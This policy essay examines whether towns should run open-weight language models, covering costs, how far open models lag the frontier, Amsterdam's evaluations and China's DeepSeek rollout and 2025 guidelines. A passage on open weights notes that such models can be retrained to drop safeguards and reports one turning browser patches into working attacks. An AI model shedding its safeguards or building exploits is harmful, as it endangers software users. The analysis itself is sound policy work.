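Once a town has copied a model's weights onto its own server, the publisher cannot switch the model off, read what the clerks type into it or change its answers. A closed model offers no such guarantee. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that a vendor may change its prices, alter how the system performs or suspend service without notice. They add that big providers often replace or retire a model version within months to about a year. A building department that spends the spring checking a closed model's answers about setbacks may have to start again in the fall. A downloaded model keeps the same abilities and faults until the town changes it.

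The guide covers a range of options between buying and building. Four of them matter most here:

| Option | What the government gains | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per use for a company's model | The fastest start, with almost no hardware | The vendor, for price, version and availability; data leave its network |
| Private copy of a closed model in an approved cloud | A stable version and stronger privacy | The vendor's license and usually a cloud company |
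| Open-weight model, adapted if necessary | Full control of the weights | Chips, staff and the publisher's next release |
| Model trained from scratch | Control of the training data as well | Thousands of chips, scarce experts and a great deal of data |

No town will train a model from scratch. DeepSeek spent about $5.6 million and 2.8 million chip-hours training its V3 model, and Lu and colleagues point out that published figures like this often leave out failed experiments. Adapting an existing model is far cheaper. A team in Singapore further trained a small open Google model on Southeast Asian languages in 1,350 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, that comes to $6,750. Hiring people who know how to do it would cost much more.

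A town with its own model still needs electricity, updates, and chips, which come from a handful of firms. The weights contain nothing about a law the state passed last month, although software can look up the relevant passage and add it to the question. A better model has to come from a publisher, and the best publishers are mostly Chinese. In data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the highest-scoring open-weight model in May 2026 was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI's open model from the previous August scored 11 points lower, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

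Companies can change their minds about publishing weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own interface. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that another major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that Washington debated a ban on open weights but decided against it. If every company stopped publishing weights, a town could keep the model it had, but that model would fall steadily further behind the newest ones.

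A town can own a model's weights without knowing what data the model was trained on. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Lu and colleagues worry that whoever trains a model influences how it frames history, politics and national identity. This hardly matters for a letter about a blocked drain, but it matters more if the town lets residents ask the model about public affairs.

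### Three months, four months or nine

How far behind are the open models? Epoch AI answers with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. The method comes from exam statistics, as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a newsletter article, explains. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and a slope *s* captures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is then

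1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Fitting all the scores at once gives each model a single capability number, even if no two models were tested on exactly the same benchmarks.

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open models took to reach each level of the index after a closed model had reached it. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the lag averaged 3.5 months, which Epoch describes as about three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied considerably. The open model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in 2024 Meta's largest Llama model briefly matched the best closed model.

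In the next study, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and looked for the most recent day on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points.

The lag depends partly on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If an open model has to score higher outright, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already beaten Kimi K2.6's score in November 2025, so by score alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when Moonshot released it in April.

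The two studies used different methods, and the first one's margin of error easily includes four months, so their estimates don't show that the lag grew from three months to four. More recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. If Ergo is the best American alternative, a town that won't use a Chinese model has to accept one that is twelve weeks further behind.

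All these figures may be too low, because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team behind the coding test WeirdML, compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are not public. It measures the lag as the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. In 2026 the lag was four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. The team suspects that the lag on real work is longer still, though it calls this speculation. Some of the difference between public and private tests could be an artifact, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is.

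The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it was about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it was six to seven months in cyber abilities.

### Models that the labs have not released

An index can only include publicly tested models. The leading companies withhold some of their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and use new ones internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company launched it through a special program on April 7. An outsider four months behind the public frontier is about five and a half months behind a lab with a six-week head start.

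A second reason is that the usual lag measures how long ago the frontier stood where open models stand now. A town planning ahead may care more about how long open models will take to match the best model that exists today. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the released American models. But scaling01 also projected in the same article that the two fastest Chinese labs would need almost nine months from Mythos Preview's launch to match it, with a range of roughly six and a half to twelve and a half. That projection extends past trends and relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, so the exact figure deserves little trust. Still, the wait to match today's best model will generally be longer than the usual lag whenever labs hold their strongest models back.

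### The best open models don't fit on one machine

Few towns could run the open-weight models that trail the frontier by three or four months. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100, a widely used Nvidia data center chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a town would need 18 of them just to hold the model.

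Smaller models are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. That lag is much longer than the one usually reported in the news, but it is more relevant to a town with one modest machine.

Amsterdam has tested whether models of roughly this size are good enough for a city's work. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 30 models for government use in Dutch, running the open ones on a single H100. They first asked a board of nine city employees what mattered in a model, and later surveyed 429 users of the city's internal chatbot. The board put particular weight on bias and energy use, while the chatbot users mostly wanted it to be good and factually accurate.

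These are the results for six of the models, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model and publisher | Runs on one H100 | Factual accuracy | Honesty | Simplifying text | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba, China) | Yes | 4 | 2 | 4 | $0.63 |
| Qwen3 32B, compressed | Yes | 3 | 2 | 4 | $0.35 |
| Mistral Small 24B (Mistral, France) | Yes | 3 | 3 | 4 | $0.15 |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss public institutions) | Yes, compressed | 2 | 3 | 4 | $0.68 |
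| GPT-4o (OpenAI, US) | No | 4 | 3 | 4 | $1.55 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | No | 4 | 1 | 4 | $0.87 |

"Honesty" here means only acknowledging the problem with a prompt that a model could not or should not answer directly, such as one with a false premise or too little information. Samson and colleagues had language models draft such prompts, checked and corrected them by hand, and tested each model on the resulting 530. GPT-5 acknowledged the problem 14% of the time, the lowest share of any model tested, and Mistral Small 41% of the time. A clerk with no lawyer to check the answers has good reason to prefer Mistral Small, even though it has less knowledge.

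The scores for factual accuracy make the small models look better than they are. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning or reduced it as far as they could, which probably lowered the scores of the strongest closed models most, and many of the tests were short. Most of the models also date from 2025 or earlier. Based on this evidence, I would not expect Qwen3 32B to match a frontier model on a hard question of zoning law.

 

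The evidence on simplifying official letters is firmer, because nearly every model scored 4 regardless of size. For this task, a town loses little by running a small model. It also doesn't need a Chinese model, since the French and Swiss ones did equally well.

### What it costs to own the machine

In Amsterdam's comparison, an open model on a rented chip is cheaper than GPT-4o or GPT-5. Electricity is a trivial part of the cost. Qwen3 32B used 0.053 kilowatt-hours per thousand prompts, which costs less than one cent at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

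But Samson and colleagues calculated the cost of open models by multiplying the time each prompt took by the chip's hourly rental price. A town that buys a server pays for it day and night, whether or not anyone is using it. Suppose a town has 50 office workers who each send 20 prompts a day, and it buys a server with one H100 to run Qwen3 32B. The prices below are round assumptions, not quotations from suppliers:

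| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Server | $40,000, replaced after four years | $10,000 |
| Electricity | Half a kilowatt around the clock, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | $660 |
| Staff | A tenth of a technician who costs $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | | About $20,700 |

The town sends 250,000 prompts in a year of 250 working days. At Amsterdam's prices, these would cost about $390 with GPT-4o and about $220 with GPT-5. Owning the server therefore costs at least 50 times as much as paying per use.

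The town's server would cost more per prompt than GPT-4o because it would sit idle for most of the day. Judging by the energy it used, the chip could answer the town's thousand or so daily prompts in about five minutes if it handled many at once. To match GPT-4o's price, the town would have to send the server some 53,000 prompts every working day, which would take more than 2,600 employees at the same rate of use.

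Ownership could look better when compared with office chatbots that charge by the user, as many do. At an assumed $25 a month each, 50 users would cost $15,000 a year, not far below the cost of the server, and ownership would be cheaper from about 70 users. A town with three office workers would pay only $900 a year for subscriptions, so the server would be a waste of money.

The other is heavier use. Amsterdam's prompts were for short tasks. If the town's staff had the model work through whole permit files, and each request took 50 times as much computing, the yearly bill at GPT-4o's price would rise to about $19,400. The town's own server could handle that work in about four hours a day, at almost no extra cost. Falling commercial prices would weaken the case for owning a server.

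A small town that buys its own server today is mostly paying for autonomy. That may be worth $20,000 a year to a government that handles child welfare files, but probably not to one that writes newsletters. Renting a chip by the hour and running an open model on it is a reasonable compromise. The cloud company could still cut the town off, but the town could take the same weights to another company, which it can't do with GPT-5. Lu and colleagues recommend spreading dependence over several suppliers for this reason, whichever option a government chooses.

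### Why cheaper AI doesn't close the gap

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why small governments may not catch up even though computing gets cheaper every year. Better chips and better algorithms both let a dollar buy more training. Training a model to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

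This has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance. When an ability first becomes possible, only the biggest investors can afford it. Mid-sized companies get it later and individuals later still, but by then the biggest investors have more advanced ones.

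A simple formula makes the point. Suppose performance *p* rises by one step whenever effective computing grows tenfold, where effective computing is spending *i* multiplied by efficiency *e*:

*p* = log₁₀(*e* × *i*)

A group of towns that spends $100,000 is then four steps behind a company that spends $1 billion. If efficiency improves tenfold, both move up one step. The towns can now do what used to cost $1 million, but the gap is still four steps because *e* cancels out when you subtract their performance from the company's. If the company also raises its spending tenfold, the gap grows to five.

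Pilz and colleagues found that the real world was more like the last case, since the largest investors were increasing their spending much faster than others and publishing less about their methods. Open weights are the main exception, because a town that downloads a model doesn't pay to train it. The capabilities it can get therefore depend less on its own budget than on what publishers give away.

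Frontier models require hardware on a far larger scale than a town could own. Amsterdam's tests used one H100. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 similar chips, and Meta used 16,000 H100s for its largest Llama 3 model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. scaling01 reports that by July 2026 several American labs were working on models of around 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3.

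Small governments might be able to combine their machines and train a model together. Volunteers and start-ups have trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. So far, these models have performed worse than similar ones trained in one place. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead even if scattered training improves, because they can adopt the same techniques and have far more chips.

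Chips matter after training as well. A government that can run ten thousand copies of a model can do far more with it than one that can run ten. A ministry with a large data center could check every permit in the country overnight, while a town with the same weights and one server might still be working through its own. Measurements of the lag don't account for this difference in computing capacity.

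### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months also doesn't say how much better the leading model is. That depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If some ability doubles every *D* months and open models are *L* months behind, the frontier is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

| The frontier doubles every | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
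| 5.5 months | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 4 | 23 |
| 1 month | 8 | 16 | 512 |

If an open-weight model is four months behind the leading model, the leading model is twice as capable if ability doubles every four months and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. Both cases could appear in an index as "four months behind".

The ability researchers most often measure this way is the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. scaling01 estimates that this length doubles about every four months. Mozilla estimates that it doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, and that open models lag by 4.4 months, which means closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. Open models would catch up if both rates continued, but it would be unwise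 to count on this, because Mozilla has campaigned for open software for decades and the WeirdML team found that the lag has been growing since early 2025.

Monthly doubling is faster than anything in these estimates, but it could happen if AI speeds up AI research. A four-month lag that a town had been comfortable with would then become a serious handicap.

The absolute gap between open and frontier models widens even when both improve at the same rate. If frontier models can handle eight-hour tasks and open models four-hour ones, and both lengths double every four months, then a year later they will handle 64-hour and 32-hour tasks. The gap will have grown from 4 hours to 32, though open models will still be four months behind and handle tasks half as long.

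Whether this matters to a town depends on the job. A letter explaining a tax bill will be no harder to write in 2027 than in 2026. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling: once a model does a job about as well as anyone needs, the leader gains nothing from further progress and everyone else catches up. Amsterdam's results for simplifying text look very much like such a ceiling. Permits, minutes and routine correspondence probably have ceilings too, and open models will reach them if they haven't already.

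Contests are different, because a model's value depends on whether it is better than the other side's. Pilz and colleagues give litigation as an example. Similarly, a town negotiating with a data center developer gains little from a model that would have been the best in the world last winter if the developer has a better one now. So open weights can add a lot to a town's capacity and autonomy even as its power relative to others declines.

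### The case for spreading AI widely, and the danger

Drago and Laine (2025) make a broader argument for local AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They fear that once AI can do most work, states and companies will no longer need people and will lose their reason to invest in them. They therefore want as many people as possible to own AI that makes them useful, before the largest companies capture most of the gains. Their proposals include open weights, cheaper local compute, tools that let small organizations adapt models to what they know, and ways to keep those organizations' data from central AI providers.

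The argument applies fairly directly to towns. A town that keeps its permit history on its own server and adapts its own model to those records still has something to bargain with when it deals with a ministry.

Drago and Laine compare this with the personal computer, which they credit with turning computing from a tool of large bureaucracies into one that strengthened everybody. That description fits the economy better than city halls, where personal computers did little to spread power. Drago and Laine also admit that powerful chips are still very expensive, and that big providers keep prices low by pooling requests from many users. The idle server in the example above doesn't get enough requests to spread its cost this way.

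The most serious objection is that open weights spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights, and anyone with some skill can then retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. Pilz and colleagues describe the spread as irreversible. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open Chinese model, GLM 5.3, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

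Kryś and colleagues point out that running a model on a large scale still takes specialized chips that most people can't afford, so publishing the weights does not give everyone the model's full abilities. This offers some protection against threats that need thousands of copies, but none against an attack that costs $1,000.

Drago and Laine accept that the danger is real but oppose locking the technology down, because that would require an authority with enormous power over AI, the outcome they most want to avoid. They would rather make the world harder to attack. Companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, cities could monitor wastewater for new diseases, and AI could rewrite old, insecure software. They add that a catastrophe would probably lead governments to centralize control, so people who favor decentralization have the most reason to pay for defenses.

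This reply is persuasive only where defenders can work faster than abilities spread. That may be true of software, since defenders can use the stronger closed models first. It looks less likely in biology because, as Pilz and colleagues note, even a very good model of proteins may not find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design. A shorter lag between closed and open models gives towns better models sooner, but it also leaves defenders less time to prepare. A few months is enough to fix a program, but hardly enough to pass and enforce a law on DNA screening.

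Many of these defenses also need a capable national government. Drago and Laine themselves call for national rules on DNA sellers and for large public programs modeled on the American effort to develop Covid vaccines. A town can sample its sewage and update its computers, but it can't regulate a laboratory in another state.

One possible compromise is a rule that delays the publication of only the most dangerous models. It would have little effect on local governments' everyday capacity, because most of a town hall's work doesn't need the newest open model and the weights that towns have already downloaded will keep working. It would hurt them more in contests with opponents who can pay for the most advanced closed models.

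## Chinese cities adopt DeepSeek and Beijing tells them to share

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering. Cities could run it themselves without a contract with DeepSeek. Within two months, dozens of local governments in China were using it, the largest known case of such governments running an open-weight model.

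China has several levels of government below the national one. Provinces are the highest, and a few very large cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing, rank as provinces. Prefectures, most of which are cities, come next, followed by counties, a level that includes the districts of big cities. National rules on AI now treat these levels differently.

Longgang, a district of the southern city of Shenzhen, was among the first to adopt DeepSeek. In early February it connected R1 to its digital infrastructure for more than 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025), an article on the city government's website. On February 18 another Shenzhen district, Futian, introduced 70 "AI employees" to help with 240 administrative tasks.

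These "employees" are DeepSeek assistants set up for particular departments and connected to local documents. For example, an official can upload the record of a case discussion and get a draft administrative penalty within seconds. In Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China’s Cities Roll Out ‘AI Public Servants’*, a Futian official said each assistant has a human "guardian" who answers for its mistakes.

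*PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a count by Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank, that 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March. China has roughly 360 provinces and prefectures, so if Zhiding counted only those, about a fifth of them had adopted the model. But the figure comes without a definition of "deployed", so a city with one chatbot could count the same as a city where every employee has an AI assistant. The examples vary a good deal. Guiyang, a provincial capital, used DeepSeek in a chatbot, a complaints hotline and an emergency dispatch system that can suggest first aid. Beijing's city government used it to answer businesses' questions about registration and forms.

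Local governments were already using large models before R1. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, lists more than 50 models developed by Chinese companies and deployed by provincial and local governments. R1 made it cheaper for other governments to do the same. Wu Yin, an economist quoted by Sixth Tone, thinks DeepSeek lowered costs enough to mark a turning point for public services.

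### What Xiamen's departments asked for

On March 19, 2025, the coastal city of Xiamen published the Xiamen City Data Administration's *List of Artificial Intelligence Application Scenario Opportunities* (2025), which invites companies to help with 110 possible uses of AI (the numbered entries come to 114). Sixteen city departments and 18 district departments proposed the uses, and most entries give the name and phone number of an official to call. The list shows what officials wanted, which may differ from what they later got.

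Many of the proposed uses are ordinary office work. The transport bureau wants DeepSeek to guide drivers through applications for ride-hailing permits. The industry bureau wants a model to check subsidy applications for duplicates. The statistics office in Haicang district gets nearly the same documents every year from a growing number of petroleum traders and would like software to do the first check. One neighborhood office wants an assistant to organize the policy documents it receives from higher levels of government.

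Some of the requests reflect local conditions that a ministry might overlook. The metro company wants customer service that understands Southern Min, the regional language. Huli district wants to monitor the temperature of vehicle batteries at charging stations to predict fires in its "urban villages", crowded former villages that the city has grown around. Requests like these support Oates's argument for letting places differ.

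The list also includes surveillance. Huli has more than 10,000 roadside video feeds but too little computing power to analyze them properly. It wants more computing power, and drones to look for illegal buildings and patrol the coast. It also wants to combine police, transport and neighborhood data to predict the movements of people it considers a threat to stability. The system would plan how to watch them and warn earlier of "mass incidents", the official term for protests and other group unrest. The city's petition office, which handles residents' complaints, wants AI to identify petitioners' emotional states.

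Such systems would give a district more power over its residents without making it less dependent on Beijing. Interest in them predates DeepSeek. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated CAICT's report on the earlier models, notes that many of the governments using those models focused on detecting and suppressing social disturbances early.

### Official results and idle data centers

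Futian reports that its assistants correct the format of documents with 95% accuracy, have cut review time by 90%, and now classify 95% of residents' requests correctly, up from 70%. These figures come from officials, not an outside evaluation, and some mean little. Shenzhen Daily lists 95% accuracy and an error rate below 5% as separate achievements, though they describe the same thing. It also reports that customizing administrative services now takes minutes instead of five days, while Sixth Tone gives the same saving for preparing customized documents. Nobody explains what a 30% rise in "company selection efficiency" measures.

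The most useful figure is the reported drop in the share of residents' requests that were misclassified, from 30% to 5%. If it is right, far fewer people should have to wait while one office passes their complaint to another. An outside researcher could check it by sampling requests from before and after the change and asking experienced staff where each should have gone, without telling them which period it came from.

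Linyi, a city in Shandong province, has also added DeepSeek to its digital government. One of the city's systems has built credit profiles of more than 14,000 businesses and helped them get loans worth 3.66 billion yuan, or about $510 million. Lenders would presumably have approved some of these loans anyway, and the total does not show how much DeepSeek contributed.

There is better evidence of waste, at least in the buildings and chips. After Beijing launched a national plan in 2022 to put more computing power in western China, developers announced over 500 data centers within two years. They had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, and many of those stood unused, according to Thome. The companies leading the projects included an MSG maker and a textile manufacturer. Wu attributes the surplus to local governments that invested for political reasons without enough regard for demand.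 Many other places still lacked the computing power to run AI services, which is a good argument for sharing.

A later report on digital government, CAICT's *数字政府建设发展研究报告* (2025), describes similar problems with software. Some local governments build overlapping systems, aim for a high number of launches and then neglect maintenance. Frontline staff fill in online forms and check in on apps to prove that they are working. CAICT is not independent, and its report argues for consolidation, but it has little obvious reason to invent waste in the government it belongs to. Most of the report's examples concern ordinary software.

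### Experiments that Beijing can stop

The way China evaluates its officials helps explain both the speed and the waste. Higher levels of government set targets for local officials and reward or punish them based on the results. As Wu explains, superiors pay little attention to how officials meet a target, which leaves them room to experiment. The system also encourages officials to produce whatever their superiors count. If superiors want to see AI in government, a new chatbot is a quick way to show progress, even if nobody uses it.

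Local experiments have sometimes shaped national law. China's first company law grew out of trials in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and its personal data law also followed local experiments. Cities still use their discretion over AI differently. Shenzhen's policies emphasize getting products to market quickly, while the city of Beijing gives more weight to public services and social stability.

But Chinese cities lack the protection that American states have against the federal government. The Communist Party's Central Committee can review, suspend, amend or spread any local experiment. Wu thinks Beijing always had the authority to control local governments and lacked only the capacity to do it effectively. If Wu is right, much of a Chinese city's freedom depends on how hard it is for Beijing to see what the city is doing.

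Local governments also depend on companies for much of their AI. Since July 2024, a Shenzhen court has used a local company's system that builds profiles of the parties to a case and recommends orders to the judge. Wu argues that companies gain influence over courts because the courts need them for updates and security and give them access to government data. A court could reduce this dependence by running an open-weight model, but it would still need somebody to build and maintain the system around the model.

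### The guidelines of October 2025

Eight months after Longgang's installation, Beijing set out how governments should organize their AI. The rules are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which the internet regulator issued on October 10 with the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency. They assign a different role to each level:

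| Level of government | Role under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Provinces | May provide computing power and models to lower levels; must set up a unified platform for managing them |
| Prefectures, including most cities | Deploy AI under their province's unified requirements |
| Counties and below | "In principle", use the computing power and models of the government above them, and do not build their own |

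"In principle" leaves room for exceptions, but the guidelines give no grounds for a county to claim one. They also include no penalties, and their stated purpose is to serve as a basic reference for government departments. They are firmer than that description suggests, because the officials who read them answer to higher levels of government.

Longgang and Futian are districts, so they belong to the county level. In February 2025 they showed the rest of the country what a district could do with DeepSeek. After October, a district that wanted to follow their example was supposed to use whatever its city or province provided.

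The two agencies justify this by arguing that scattered systems create security risks, which central management and common safeguards would prevent. They want to avoid "model silos", in which each government has a model that others cannot reuse, and they warn against duplicate construction and wasted resources. They prefer that one place build a system and many places and departments use it. They also want to spare frontline staff from "digital formalism", such as using a pointless system or entering the same data repeatedly.

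Local governments can still choose among 13 suggested types of use to suit local conditions, including answering residents' questions, inspecting bridges and warning of disasters. They can also build their own collections of documents for a model to consult. A county could therefore have the shared model answer questions using the county's own rules on market stalls, even though the county controls neither the model nor the machine it runs on.

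Under other provisions, departments doing general work such as drafting documents and answering questions should use only products that have been filed with the internet regulator. Departments must decide which questions a model should refuse, monitor its output for illegal or "sensitive" content, and draw on the news media's experience of content review when vetting training data. They must also keep logs and audit them regularly. Each province is to keep a single inventory of the computing power, models and datasets in its territory, and to use its platforms to help monitor the models.

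### What has happened since

In its December 2025 study of digital government, CAICT endorsed the same division of labor, saying that the lowest levels of government should generally stop building large platforms and use those of higher levels. But the study also found that in poorer regions, where provinces build most systems for everyone, local governments have little ability to adjust them, and some of the systems fit local needs badly. Some provincial platforms for government apps cannot handle the number of users, so they respond slowly and take a long time to repair. These findings are somewhat more credible because CAICT itself wants more consolidation.

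The institute therefore recommends that provinces leave cities and counties some room to adapt shared systems and develop new functions. The savings it reports come from older technology. In Anhui province, for instance, a single system of 63 self-service terminals cost about 67.5% less than letting each department install its own. This is another official figure, and it is weak evidence of how much sharing a language model would save.

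The guidelines have not ended local projects. In February 2026, Minhang, a district of Shanghai, was inviting bids for a platform to support applications of large models, according to the Shanghai Government Procurement Network's tender notice *闵行区大模型应用能力支撑平台建设项目* (2026). Minhang may be building its own system, which would suggest that the rule is weak, or it may want software that connects its departments to models run by Shanghai, which is roughly what Beijing asked for.

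Governments are still looking for new uses. A separate CAICT study with Peking University, *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), describes government AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks, as moving from trials toward large-scale use. In July 2026 Chongqing's municipal government sent its districts and counties a five-year AI plan to carry out, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The plan's target is more than 90% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2030.

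Some cities hope to supply AI systems to others. The Shenzhen government's *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第五批）*, an undated list of requests like Xiamen's, lists 50 government uses for AI. The first is a system to advise roughly 500,000 people involved in labor disputes and help officials monitor the cases. The city's labor department expects that other provinces could adopt it with a few local changes. A city that builds a widely used system could gain influence over how other local governments work, even without becoming more independent of Beijing.

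### Saving money or keeping control

Beijing may have issued the guidelines to save money through economies of scale, or to gain more control over what local governments do with AI.

Counties can save money by sharing machines that each would rarely use. Suppose, as an invented example, that a province has 100 counties and each buys a $500,000 machine that is busy 5% of the time. The counties spend $50 million on work that five machines could do if demand were perfectly even. A shared center with 15 machines would cost $7.5 million and leave plenty of room for busy periods.

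The policy's history also fits this explanation. CAICT traces the demand for consolidation to a 2015 national plan that called for merging scattered government data centers. That was ten years before R1, so the policy did not begin as a response to cities running their own language models. Budgets have since tightened, and the idle data centers are a real problem. Japan, a democracy, has also moved its municipalities toward shared national systems.

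But saving money doesn't explain everything in the guidelines, which treat a poor rural county the same as a district like Longgang, with 20,000 civil servants. In the earlier example of a town with its own server, owning the machine cost the same per prompt as GPT-4o once the town had about 2,600 employees. R1 needs much more hardware than the model in that example, but Longgang has nearly eight times as many staff and may well be large enough to run its own system economically.

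Governments can also share chips without sharing a model. A county could run its own version of an open-weight model in the province's data center. Each additional model takes up memory and somebody has to test it, but the county would still avoid buying an expensive machine that sits idle. Neighboring counties could get some of the same savings by pooling their money. The guidelines instead direct each county to the resources of the government above it.

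The explanation based on control also has a problem, because Beijing doesn't need shared models to restrict what AI tells residents. The rules on filing, refusals and content apply to government models wherever they run. Sharing does add a better view of local officials. If a county's requests pass through a provincial platform, the province could see which files county officials examine, which policies they are considering and how often they use the system. That could give the central authorities some of the capacity that Wu says they have lacked.

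The guidelines encourage governments to analyze video and help law enforcement find leads, so control in this sense does not mean protecting residents from local surveillance. Huli's proposal to track people it considers a threat to stability fits Beijing's priorities.

Some local officials evidently see consolidation as a loss of power. CAICT complains that they misunderstand it as merging systems and moving authority upward. They may be right that authority is moving upward, but they also have budgets to defend. The same study notes that departments' systems and data are closely tied to their powers, resources and performance reviews, so the officials' resistance alone can't show what Beijing intended.

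Better evidence would come from how provinces apply the rule:

| What to look for | If saving money is the main aim | If control is the main aim |
|---|---|---|
| A large district shows that its own system is cheaper | It gets an exception | It still has to use the higher level's model |
| A county asks to run its own model on shared chips | The province agrees if the county pays the extra cost | The province refuses, even if the cost is small |
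| The province holds logs of local requests | It uses them to plan capacity and fix faults | It uses them to judge officials or investigate dissent |
| Chips become much cheaper | The rule loosens | The rule stays the same |

No single row would settle the question. For example, a province might refuse an exception because it lacks the staff to check another model. Spending records from before and after consolidation would also help, especially if they included the time county staff lose when a provincial system is slow or fits their work badly.

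On the present evidence, economies of scale probably explain much of the sharing of hardware, but they are a less convincing reason for making a big district use the same model as its superiors. The guidelines support both motives, and an official in Beijing could easily have both.

The motive makes little difference to the districts' autonomy. Open weights let Longgang equip 20,000 civil servants with R1 within weeks of its release, which increased the district's capacity even if official figures exaggerate the results. DeepSeek cannot take back weights that a district has downloaded. But the district's officials answer to higher levels of government, which can order them to stop using the model, so Beijing could withdraw any autonomy that open weights gave Longgang.

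## Sharing the cost: public compute in New York and California, joint purchasing by cities, and Japan's municipal cloud

Under China's guidelines, counties are to use the models and machines of the government above them. Towns could instead share with each other or use systems that a state builds for all of them, and Agrawal and Fox expect AI to make this kind of cooperation more valuable. Whether small governments can get economies of scale this way and still keep control depends a good deal on what they share. Any number of towns can copy the same contract template, but towns that share chips need someone to decide whose work runs first.

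### New York's Empire AI

In 2024 Governor Kathy Hochul launched Empire AI, a consortium that builds shared computers at the University at Buffalo for AI research. It has ten members: New York's state and city university systems, six private universities, a medical school and the Flatiron Institute, a research center run by the Simons Foundation.

The Empire AI consortium has more than $500 million in public and private backing, including up to $340 million in state capital funding, according to the University at Buffalo (2025). A gift from the Simons Foundation paid for the first machine. Empire AI's *Press Releases* describe a plan to fund a 2025 expansion with $90 million from the state, $50 million from new members and $25 million over ten years from the state university system. Three institutions then joined. If they split the $50 million equally, each paid almost $17 million, which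 is more than most towns could afford.

The first machine, Alpha, started work in October 2024 with 192 Nvidia chips, a mix of H100s and newer H200s, according to RPI, one of the member universities. Its successor, Beta, cost $40 million. *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (Office of Governor Hochul, August 2026) calls it the most powerful academic research computer in the country, with 11 times Alpha's training capacity and 40 times its inference capacity. A permanent facility, Gamma, should be ready by the end of 2027.

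These machines are large by university standards but much smaller than those AI companies use. A month before Alpha opened, xAI announced that its Colossus data center in Memphis was running 100,000 H100s. If Beta's training capacity really equals that of eleven Alphas, it is equivalent to about 2,100 H100s, or 2% of what xAI had two years earlier. DeepSeek used about that many chips to train V3. Beta could repeat that training run in roughly eight weeks, but no other project could use it during that time.

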